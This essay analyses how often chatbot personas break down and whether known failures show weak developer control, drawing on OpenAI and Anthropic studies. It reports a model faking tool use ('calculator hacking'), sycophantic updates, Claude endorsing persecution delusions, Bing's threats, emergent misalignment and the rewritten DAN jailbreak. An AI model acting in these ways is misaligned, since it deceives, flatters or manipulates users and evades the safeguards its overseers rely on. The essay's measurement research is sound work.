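The last column concerns ChatGPT's behaviour, but OpenAI gave only the relative change. A 65% fall could take the share of substandard replies from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. The row on attachment comes closest to persona. Under OpenAI's guidelines, its models should support users' real-world relationships, so a ChatGPT that encouraged someone to prefer it to their friends would be out of character. The 80% fall in that row is a big improvement, but readers can't work out how often ChatGPT still does this.

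OpenAI did publish absolute scores for tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, in which the new model met the guidelines 92% of the time and the previous one 27%. Like the self-harm estimates, these scores can't be applied to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. A test made from one model's failures also tends to make its successor look better than it is, because the successor will have different weak spots.

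OpenAI compared the detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improve. The definitions were also hard to apply. Psychiatrists and other clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Judges would probably agree no more often on whether a reply was too cold or too flattering.

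### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the kind of sample needed to estimate a base rate. The researchers analysed 1.5 million randomly sampled consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Clio, a tool that has language models classify and summarise conversations so that staff don't have to read them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

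They looked for conversations in which the chatbot might disempower the user by distorting their picture of reality, taking over their moral judgements, or taking over their personal decisions and actions. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

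The most common severe problem was the potential to distort reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Typically, the user looked for validation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. One group of conversations contained elaborate claims of surveillance and persecution, which Claude repeatedly endorsed with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

Some of this is clearly about persona. If Anthropic intends Claude to be honest, a Claude that assures a frightened person that the neighbours are spies has departed from its intended character. But a conversation could also count as disempowering because the user asked for love messages and sent them word for word, even though Claude was a helpful assistant throughout. The study would also miss many persona breakdowns. If Claude had called itself the Warden and insulted Marta over her cake, it would not have distorted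 her beliefs or decisions. The figure of 1 in 1,300 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of persona breakdowns.

The sample was large enough to make random error unimportant. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and chance would move that number by only about 6% either way. Classification errors matter more. If Opus had wrongly rated one in 2,000 of the 1.5 million conversations as severe, it would have produced 750 false cases. The first filter probably reduced false cases by removing most of the ordinary conversations, but it also removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant ones. Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which suggests its judgement was generally sound but doesn't show how often it mistook moderate cases for severe ones.

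The researchers themselves found one kind of mistake. The classifier was meant to flag users who treated Claude as an authority, for instance by calling it "Master", but it also flagged a good number of conversations in which users made Claude call *them* master.

The results differed greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

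Sharma and colleagues also reported that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers acknowledge that a change in who gives ratings could explain the increase, because the data came from conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, much as the first users of ChatGPT's flattering update had seemed to like it.

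### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a way to estimate, before releasing a model, how often it will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about its use of tools. After release, the researchers graded the new model's real conversations in the same way to check the predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

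Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning credit in training without doing the task as intended. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved.

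None of the 20 categories covers persona, but the design could measure it with a suitable grading instruction. The researchers fixed their predictions before inspecting the real results for GPT-5.4, although they changed the method once after the model's release. They also set about 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect new misbehaviour. By the rule of three, about 100,000 replies without misbehaviour would support an upper limit that low.

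A replay would be least reliable for persona drift, because the old model wrote the earlier replies and the new model can't build on its own flattery. In preliminary tests, the researchers saw little benefit from simulating several turns, but they were predicting other kinds of misbehaviour. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business customers, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. People probably use temporary chats for what they least want to keep, so the sample may have too few personal conversations.

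Rates also varied over the life of a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may have caused some of this variation. A base rate measured in March may therefore be out of date by May.

### Who contributes to public collections

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's conversations, but they can use public collections. Williams and colleagues repeated their method with one of these, WildChat, and the predictions of ChatGPT's real rates were weaker but still informative. That is encouraging for independent researchers, who could replay the same conversations with models from several companies.

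The people in these collections are unusual chatbot users, however. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations, through a page on Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers. Another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from a website where people test and compare language models. Both probably contain too many people who are testing a chatbot and too few who rely on one every evening. People who know that strangers may read their messages also have a reason to leave out anything intimate. And because WildChat's users didn't go through OpenAI's own app, their conversations don't show how ChatGPT behaves with its usual hidden instructions and memory.

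Donated conversations have similar problems. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with coding assistants from 29 volunteers. The three largest donors supplied 23% of the sessions analysed, and the donors came disproportionately from one professional network. Such a collection can show that something happens in real work, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens among programmers in general.

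### Therapy, philosophy and the Assistant Axis

Researchers who have no real conversations can simulate them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured persona more directly than any of the studies above, by examining numbers inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it answered a fixed set of questions, both as itself and while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. They subtracted the average activity for the characters from the model's normal activity and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual assistant character. When they pushed a model's activity away from the assistant end, it became more likely to claim a human name and life story, and when they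 pushed harder, its replies often turned mystical or theatrical. This is good evidence that the axis is related to persona.

Other language models then played users in four kinds of conversation. Each kind had five invented users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per kind, of up to 15 turns each. The tested models stayed within their normal range in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This pattern held for all three tested models and all three models that played users.

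The simulated users might have caused the drift. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that language models debating each other shift their partners' style towards their own, some much more strongly than others. Three different simulated users produced the same pattern, so one model's peculiarities can't explain it. All three could still differ from people in some shared way, such as writing longer and more eloquent confessions.

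Lu and colleagues also found that a reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the differences in position, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. So part of a chatbot's apparent gradual loss of character may come from users asking increasingly strange questions. Messages moved the models away from the assistant end when they disclosed distress, demanded descriptions of inner experience, or requested writing in a particular voice. Some writing tasks are therefore less safe than the average for writing suggests.

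A shift along the axis is not by itself a breakdown. In a separate test, models that had moved further from the assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question afterwards, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). A model playing an angel moved about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but gave fewer harmful answers. The study plots averages over 100 conversations, so the plots don't show how many of those conversations a reader would call breakdowns. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots and had no hidden instructions. These results therefore can't be used to estimate a breakdown rate for Claude or ChatGPT, although they do suggest where to look for breakdowns.

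### A favourite programming language

Coding looks safe in Lu and colleagues' results, but Ding and colleagues found signs of drift during coding. Their main test used a real session between a programmer and a coding assistant, with 1,242 messages from the user and 9,643 steps by the assistant. At 12 points in the session, they copied the conversation and added an unrelated question, such as what the assistant's favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A language model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

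After the filler, a model typically answered that it had no preferences, but after the real session it was more likely to say "Python". Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session.

The results are less clear across all 57 sessions. The original judge scored Claude Sonnet 5 an average of 0.165 points lower after real sessions, but judges from five model families disagreed even on the direction of the average change. Combining the scores of two of them gave a change indistinguishable from zero. The judges did agree on which models drifted more, and simple counts of features such as hedging phrases also showed a shift in the main session. The answers evidently changed, but how far that change counts as drift depends on the judge.

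Whether a change in manner is a fault also depends on what the developer wanted. To restore the model's usual manner, the researchers sent it a reminder that it had no aesthetic preferences. But a developer who wants a chatbot with opinions might be happy for it to say it likes Python. Without the developer's description of the persona, judges can measure a change in manner but can't tell whether it is a fault.

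The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues examined how models answered coding requests, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question. A long session may leave the model's ordinary work unaffected but make it less guarded when someone asks it about itself. Very few programmers ask such questions while fixing a bug, so this kind of drift could be widespread among models and still rarely show up in use.

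Ding and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that drift builds up over time. In their full set of sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. It did not reliably disappear when the assistant summarised the conversation to save space. The models differed widely. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, so an average over models would describe neither well.

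### From rates by subject to an overall rate

If breakdowns are common in some subjects and rare in others, the overall rate depends on how people use the chatbot. To calculate it, researchers multiply the base rate for each type of conversation by that type's share of use and add up the results. Here is an invented example with a million conversations:

| Type of conversation | Share of use | Base rate | Breakdowns |
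|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and technical questions | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Writing and general information | 40% | 1 in 20,000 | 20 |
| Personal and emotional matters | 8% | 1 in 1,000 | 80 |
| Talk about the chatbot itself | 2% | 1 in 200 | 100 |
| All conversations | 100% | About 1 in 4,900 | 205 |

The last two types make up a tenth of use but produce 88% of the breakdowns. A test with equal numbers of all four types, as in Lu and colleagues' simulation, would give an average rate of about 1 in 660. That is more than seven times the real overall rate, even though the rate for each type is correct.

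The overall breakdown rate can also change even if the chatbot stays the same. If personal conversations doubled to 16% of use and coding fell to 42%, the million conversations would include about 284 breakdowns instead of 205. A developer that looked only at the total might blame its latest update. For the same reason, Claude's overall rate would be a poor guide to a companion app's rate, even if both ran on the same model, because Claude is used heavily for software.

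A purely random sample is inefficient. Of 3,000 random conversations, only about 60 would concern the chatbot itself. If none of those 60 showed a breakdown, the rate in such conversations could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. Researchers can instead sample 3,000 conversations of each type and weight the results by each type's share of use, but outsiders rarely have reliable figures for those shares.

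The overall rate, 1 breakdown in 4,900 conversations in this example, also doesn't show how much the risk varies between users. Someone who only discusses programming would see a breakdown once in 100,000 conversations on average, while someone who talks to the chatbot about loneliness every night would see one about every three years.

### Forecasting replies too rare to observe

A sample of a million conversations will probably contain no example of a behavior that occurs once in ten million. A chatbot with three billion conversations a month would still show that behavior about 300 times a month. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating such risks from small tests.

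They use the fact that a chatbot doesn't always answer the same message in the same way. A message that got a harmless reply might have got a bad one in one try out of 10,000, and researchers can measure that probability by sampling many replies or by reading the probabilities from the model. They then look at how the worst messages get worse as the number of messages grows. In an invented example, suppose the worst of ten messages has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad reply, and the worst of 100 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase:

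| Number of messages | Chance for the worst message | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten worst messages in the test. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to worry, but far too low for comparing two similar products. Because the forecasts rest on only ten messages, they are also sensitive to which messages are in the test.

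A language model wrote the messages in the misuse tests, which were requests for dangerous substances. To forecast persona breakdowns in ordinary use, researchers would need ordinary messages, along with the earlier turns of each conversation. They would also need many of them, because small differences between messages matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reworded harmful requests 25 times each and found that rewording could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. It concludes that an estimate for a single wording doesn't indicate how a model will behave in general.

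Another approach estimates a very small probability by breaking it into larger ones. If one message in ten gets a rather long reply, one in ten of those gets a very long reply, and so on for five steps, the longest replies have a probability of 1 in 100,000. At each step, the researchers generate new messages similar to the ones that got the longest replies, so they don't have to wait for rare ones to turn up. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to study excessively long and repetitive replies, with as few as 200 tests per estimate. Length is easy to measure, but a judge's score for hostility would be much noisier. The researchers also built their messages mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

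All of these methods save on testing, but none can make up for test messages that differ from what people really write.

### What developers publish, and what outsiders could check

Other developers, like Microsoft with Bing, choose which behaviours to measure and which results to publish. If a company tracks 20 measures that move up or down at random between two models, about ten will improve by chance. If the company publishes only those, readers will see improvement on every reported measure.

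These developers' studies are more candid than that. OpenAI's researchers published a prediction that was wrong by a factor of 21, and Anthropic's study reported that users preferred conversations that might harm them. Neither result helps the company that published it, which makes both more believable. But the choice of subject is also a selection effect. Companies had good reason to study suicide and delusions first, because these can lead to deaths. As a result, the public knows roughly how many ChatGPT users show signs of mania each week, but none of these studies gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot drops its persona.

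The law does little to fill the gap. The incident-reporting rules described earlier cover serious harms and don't require public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice expect developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to monitor them after release, but neither specifies a method for analysing the data. As of May 2026, they knew of no place besides the EU, California and New York that required AI-specific incident reports. None of the rules they describe would require a developer that knew its chatbot's base rate to publish it.

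Outsiders can already check some of the research. Ding and colleagues released their sessions, scores and software, so anyone can rerun the analysis with a different judge. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so outsiders can apply the same definitions to other conversations, but nobody outside Anthropic can apply them to the original 1.5 million.

For individual cases, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and give investigators access on request. The proposal is meant for AI agents that cause harm, but the same records would settle many arguments about screenshots. Logs could show whether the chatbot wrote the words, and which model version, hidden instructions and saved memories were in use at the time.

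Estimating the base rate of breakdowns requires access to a random sample of all conversations, because logs of known breakdowns contain no ordinary ones. An auditor would have to draw the sample, or at least watch the company draw it, and publish the definition of breakdown before seeing any results. To protect users' privacy, the auditor could run a detector on the company's computers and take away only the counts. Checking the detector would be hard, because someone would have to read some of the conversations, including ones it did not flag. Users could give permission for that, but those who agreed might have less to hide than those who refused.

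## From known breakdowns to claims about control

Outsiders can't draw a random sample of conversations, so they argue from the breakdowns they have heard about. Many conclude that developers have weak control over their chatbots' personas. That claim can mean at least six different things, some much easier to prove than others.

### Six claims about control

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Main selection effect |
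|---|---|---|
| A breakdown is possible | One authentic case | Almost none, apart from fakes |
| Little pressure is enough to cause one | The exact prompts, with every attempt counted | People publish the prompts that worked |
| Breakdowns are frequent in ordinary use | A random sample of conversations | Striking and provoked cases become known more often |
| Breakdowns are becoming more frequent | Two samples, measured in the same way | Reporting changes with public attention |
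| One developer does worse than another | The same measurement for both | The more famous product gets more scrutiny |
| Developers can't predict what a change will do | Forecasts recorded before many releases, then checked | Surprises make news and correct forecasts don't |

Gemini's "please die" message shows that a breakdown is possible, because Google hosted the conversation and didn't dispute it. It can't establish any of the other claims, although people often cite such cases as evidence that breakdowns are frequent.

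The claim about light pressure can also go out of date. In December 2022, users discovered that ChatGPT would give forbidden answers if they told it to play DAN, a character who could "do anything now". OpenAI blocked the prompt, users rewrote it, and DAN went through at least 13 versions in about a year. According to Understanding AI, developers eventually stopped most casual users from bypassing the restrictions, though experts still can. A list of famous prompts includes many that no longer work, so it makes current products look easier to break than they are.

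### The argument from breakdowns to weak control

Most versions of the argument have this form:

1. Developers want their chatbots to stay in persona and work hard to achieve it.
2. Chatbots from some of the best-funded developers have plainly broken down anyway.
3. The causes lie in how language models work, so they affect every developer.
4. Developers therefore have weak control over persona.

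Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made an early case of this kind in February 2023. He collected screenshots of hostile replies from Bing's chatbot and wrote that he was surprised at how bad its fine-tuning (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) appeared to be. He judged the chatbot against what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted, and he thought many of its failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. He also raised the "scary hypothesis" that Bing might use a larger model and that failures like these might be harder to remove from more capable models.

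The comparison with ChatGPT is unusually robust to selection effects. ChatGPT had far more users than Bing's preview, and many were trying hard to break it, so if the two were equally prone to making threats, the public should have been more likely to hear of threats from ChatGPT. But the comparison shows only that Bing's release was worse than ChatGPT's. It counts against the idea that nobody could keep a chatbot polite, because ChatGPT was mostly polite.

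The scary hypothesis has held up less well. Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4, and in March 2023 OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT, apparently after more training than Bing's version had received. Reporters were by then looking for threats like Bing's, but no comparable series became known. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce bizarre replies. If so, a rushed release explains the breakdowns better than any limit on what training can do.

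Understanding AI offers more support for the premise that the causes are general. Besides persona drift, it describes emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing changes its character elsewhere. In early 2025, a group supervised by the researcher Owain Evans trained a model to write insecure code. When asked afterwards whom it would invite to a dinner party, the model sometimes chose Hitler and Goebbels. A week before publishing, Evans asked AI safety researchers to predict the results, and few if any succeeded.

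The effect didn't appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or when they told it the insecure code was for teaching. They argue that a helpful assistant has no reason to sabotage a user's code, so the training favours a malicious character, which the model then plays in other conversations too. Sharan Maiya, who works on character training, told Understanding AI that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training."

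This is good evidence that a developer can change a persona without meaning to, but not that developers often do, because Evans's group chose harmful training material and the result attracted attention for being so strange. The experiments with code meant for teaching also suggest that developers can prevent the effect once they understand it. Metal fatigue affects every aircraft, but airlines inspect for it and crashes from it are rare. General causes are therefore evidence that developers have weak control only if those causes also produce frequent breakdowns under normal practice, which the famous cases can't establish.

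### Rare failures and 500 million users

The best reply to the argument is that even a very reliable chatbot will break down regularly if enough people use it. In April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week and the persona broke in one conversation in a million, there would be 500 breakdowns a week, or 26,000 a year. If one in 1,000 of those became known, the public would hear of 26 a year from ChatGPT alone. The table of best-known cases has seven in nine years, from all developers.

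The existence of famous cases does not show that control is weak, since a reliable product could also produce a few. However, a far less reliable product could have produced the same short list if fewer of its breakdowns became known, so a developer who cites the list as reassurance makes the same mistake as a critic who cites it as proof of failure.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures when a chatbot has billions of conversations. Williams and colleagues graded real ChatGPT replies for "emotional reliance", which covers encouraging harmful dependency or exclusivity in the user's relationship with the chatbot. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader found it in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, or about 1 in 3,100, so ChatGPT avoided this fault in 99.97% of replies. At the same rate, three billion conversations a month with only one reply each would include about 960,000 such replies.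 This total is only an illustration, because the rate comes from one family of models and a filtered part of its traffic. But both figures could be accurate, and a developer could quote the percentage while a critic quoted the total.

The reply about scale also doesn't cover every famous case. An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users by default. The large audience helps explain why people noticed within days, but the update would have been just as faulty with 500 users.

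### Counting releases instead of conversations

A release-wide failure is a fault that one update or instruction change introduces into a large share of conversations at once. It makes more sense to count these failures by release than by conversation. Developers also make most of their decisions about persona release by release, so counting releases comes closer to measuring what people usually mean by control.

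The denominator is much smaller for updates than for conversations, and it is partly public. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness since launching GPT-4o a year earlier. If the flattering update was one of the five, at least 20% of them had a serious fault. By comparison, ten known breakdowns in a billion conversations show only that the base rate is at least 1 in 100 million.

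A widespread fault is also harder to miss. If breakdowns become known independently, the average wait for the first known case is

1 ÷ (breakdowns per day × reporting probability)

The table applies this to an invented chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| Fault | Breakdowns per day | Reporting probability | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and striking | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 days |
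| Widespread and striking | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Widespread and mild | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 100 days |

If a large developer's chatbot had a widespread, striking fault, somebody would probably publish an example on the first day. If no such failure is known, there probably wasn't one. A lack of published examples is very weak evidence that rare breakdowns didn't happen.

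The whole industry has probably released a few dozen major updates, though nobody keeps a full list. If five large developers had each released three a year since the start of 2023, the total would be about 56 by autumn 2026. Bing's launch and the flattering update are two clear failures, which would be roughly 4% of that total. The true share could be higher, because some failures may have gone unnoticed.

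### Quiet faults and small numbers

The mild fault in the table could stay hidden for months, as real ones have. The press began covering ChatGPT's goblins about five months after OpenAI's staff first measured them, and Claude's bedtime advice about two months after users began to describe it. In both cases, people also had to see that scattered oddities formed a pattern, so public recognition comes later than the first post.

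Even hostility may go unnoticed where few journalists are looking. After Bing's chatbot became notorious, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote that versions of it had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Users later found what appear to be hostile exchanges from November 2022. Those markets may have had an earlier version built on a different model, so the lack of complaints could reflect better behaviour. But if the exchanges are genuine, the chatbot was insulting people at least two months before its hostility became widely known.

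The record of releases is fairly complete for sudden, unpleasant changes to popular English-language products, but much less complete for pleasant or gradual changes and for smaller markets.

The other difficulty is the small sample. One failure in five updates gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the chance that such an update fails. If Altman was right that "the last couple" of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, the count becomes two in five and the range shifts upwards but remains very wide. Successive releases also aren't independent, since GPT-5.5 inherited its goblins from the training behind earlier models.

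The one-in-five figure is also a product of selection. OpenAI gave the number of updates while explaining why one had failed. Suppose ten developers each released five updates, one of the 50 failed, and only the developer responsible published a count. Readers would see a failure rate of one in five when the true rate was one in 50.

It isn't obvious which changes belong in the denominator. OpenAI expected the flattering update to be fairly subtle, and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A list of major updates could therefore leave out some of the changes most likely to cause surprises. Both of Grok's failures in 2025 followed changes to its instructions, which a developer can make many times a month without announcing them. Counting those failures in the numerator would mean counting every such change in the denominator, and only the developers know how many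 there were.

### What one explained failure can prove

One case is enough to support some claims about control, provided that somebody has found its cause. Selection effects distort estimates of how often breakdowns happen, but they distort comparisons between replies with and without a suspected cause much less, because the result doesn't depend on how the case became public.

The best example is the goblins, which OpenAI traced to a training reward for the Nerdy style. OpenAI reports that mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when it retired the style in mid-March. If this account is accurate, OpenAI's own choice of reward changed its chatbot's manner in a way it had not foreseen. That would be enough to disprove the claim that OpenAI always knows what its rewards will do to a persona, however many other rewards worked as planned.

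A post-mortem, a developer's published account of what went wrong, can also reveal something about releases that went well. Before April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it says its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Any earlier updates that went through the same process and weren't too flattering therefore avoided the problem without a test for it.

The same accounts are also evidence of considerable control. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, and retiring one style sharply reduced the number of goblins. OpenAI could strongly influence the persona and undo a change once it understood the problem, but it had failed to foresee the effects of its own choices. Calling this "weak control" obscures the difference between influencing a persona and predicting the effects of a change. No single case, however well explained, shows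 how often developers are surprised.

All of this depends on the developer's word, which is better supported in some cases than in others. OpenAI published its longer explanation of the flattering update within a week of the rollback, called it an "early assessment", and wrote only that each of several changes "may have played a part". Its explanation of the goblins is better supported, because it includes counts from real use and a comparison of training rewards. Outsiders can check a small part of it, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instructions against goblins. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could have tested whether the habit remained without those instructions, though not whether the Nerdy reward had caused it.

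Developers also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others, since a fault they have already fixed is more comfortable to announce than one they don't understand. Microsoft blamed long sessions for Bing's behaviour, although it also occurred in several short exchanges. xAI's explanation for Grok's behaviour left out an instruction the company had added on purpose.

The cases that developers explain are also a selected group. By March 2025, editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% didn't meet the database's definition of an official response. Many were statements requested by journalists or regulators, and these often blamed users or another company. The few official responses, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, promised improvement without saying what the company had learned. OpenAI's two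 detailed accounts came later and are unusual. If developers mostly explain faults they have managed to trace, published explanations make breakdowns look better understood than they typically are.

Aviation has partly solved this problem. Richards and colleagues note that specialist teams investigate aircraft incidents extensively and publish the details. No such team routinely investigates chatbot breakdowns, so the company that caused one usually also decides how much to explain.

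### Forecasts checked against real use

A post-mortem can show that a developer was surprised once, but supporting the broader claim that developers can't predict what a change will do requires a record of both successful and failed forecasts. Williams and colleagues provide a rare example of such a record in their study, in which a new model answered earlier ChatGPT conversations. They settled the forecasts below after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at how it had behaved in real use.

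Although none of its 20 categories measures persona as such, three come close. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Abusive or threatening language | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The forecast for emotional dependence was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the actual rate was two and a half times as high. Claims of real-world experiences, such as having visited a restaurant, fell as forecast, but by much less. Abusive language became slightly more common, although the forecast implied a decrease. It is the weakest guide to persona because the category may include insults that a user asked for.

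These three forecasts were worse than the typical one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, while these were off by factors of about 1.7 to 3. Some other forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.4 misreported its use of tools about three times as often as its predecessor, and the predicted rate was within 5% of the real one. Behaviour related to persona may be harder to predict, but three categories from one release are too few to tell.

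The study also tested the older method, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and which OpenAI has relied on for launch decisions. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The older tests gave the right direction in seven, about as many as would be expected by chance. In three of the six misses, neither model had failed the older tests, so the forecast was no change. The new method was right in 12 of the 13, although the researchers made the forecasts for nine of them retrospectively.

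For these kinds of content, then, the claim that developers can't predict the effects of a change was close to true with the older tests. It would be much less true with the new method, if that does as well on forecasts made entirely before a release. But OpenAI says the new method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, three billion conversations a month with one reply each would still include 15,000 breakdowns.

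The researchers also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. Across four releases, they knew of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT, the "calculator hacking" mentioned earlier, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Their method would have caught it before release. The four releases included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which were mentioning goblins increasingly often in the same months. The researchers were looking for misalignment, and frequent mentions of goblins presumably didn't count. A developer can therefore find nothing new in a careful audit and still release a chatbot whose manner has changed.

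### Two developers with the same base rate

Differences in attention are especially likely to distort claims that one developer has less control than another. Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, have chatbots that break down at the same rate per conversation. Alder has ten times as many conversations, and because reporters and bored users watch it more closely, each of its breakdowns is four times as likely to become known.

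| Per year | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Breakdowns | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Reporting probability | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Known breakdowns | 40 | 1 |

Alder's chatbot looks 40 times worse than Birch's in the known cases. Dividing by the number of conversations removes the tenfold difference in use, but Alder's still looks four times worse because it gets more attention. If Birch's chatbot actually broke down four times as often per conversation as Alder's, the two would look equally reliable after that correction.

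One notorious breakdown can also make later ones more likely to be reported, because more people test the product and more editors want the next story. A developer will look worse than others whose chatbots make the same mistakes if its chatbot answers users in public, as xAI's Grok does on X, or if it publishes candid post-mortems.

Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. This doesn't show whether these companies are more or less careless than smaller ones, because they also have many more users and receive far more coverage.

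A fairer comparison would give both chatbots the same conversations and grade the replies in the same way. Outsiders could use the public WildChat collection for this. OpenAI found that replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the collection predates the model. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. All the models were OpenAI's, and the researchers don't know whether WildChat, which consists of old ChatGPT conversations, would predict the behaviour of other companies' models as well.
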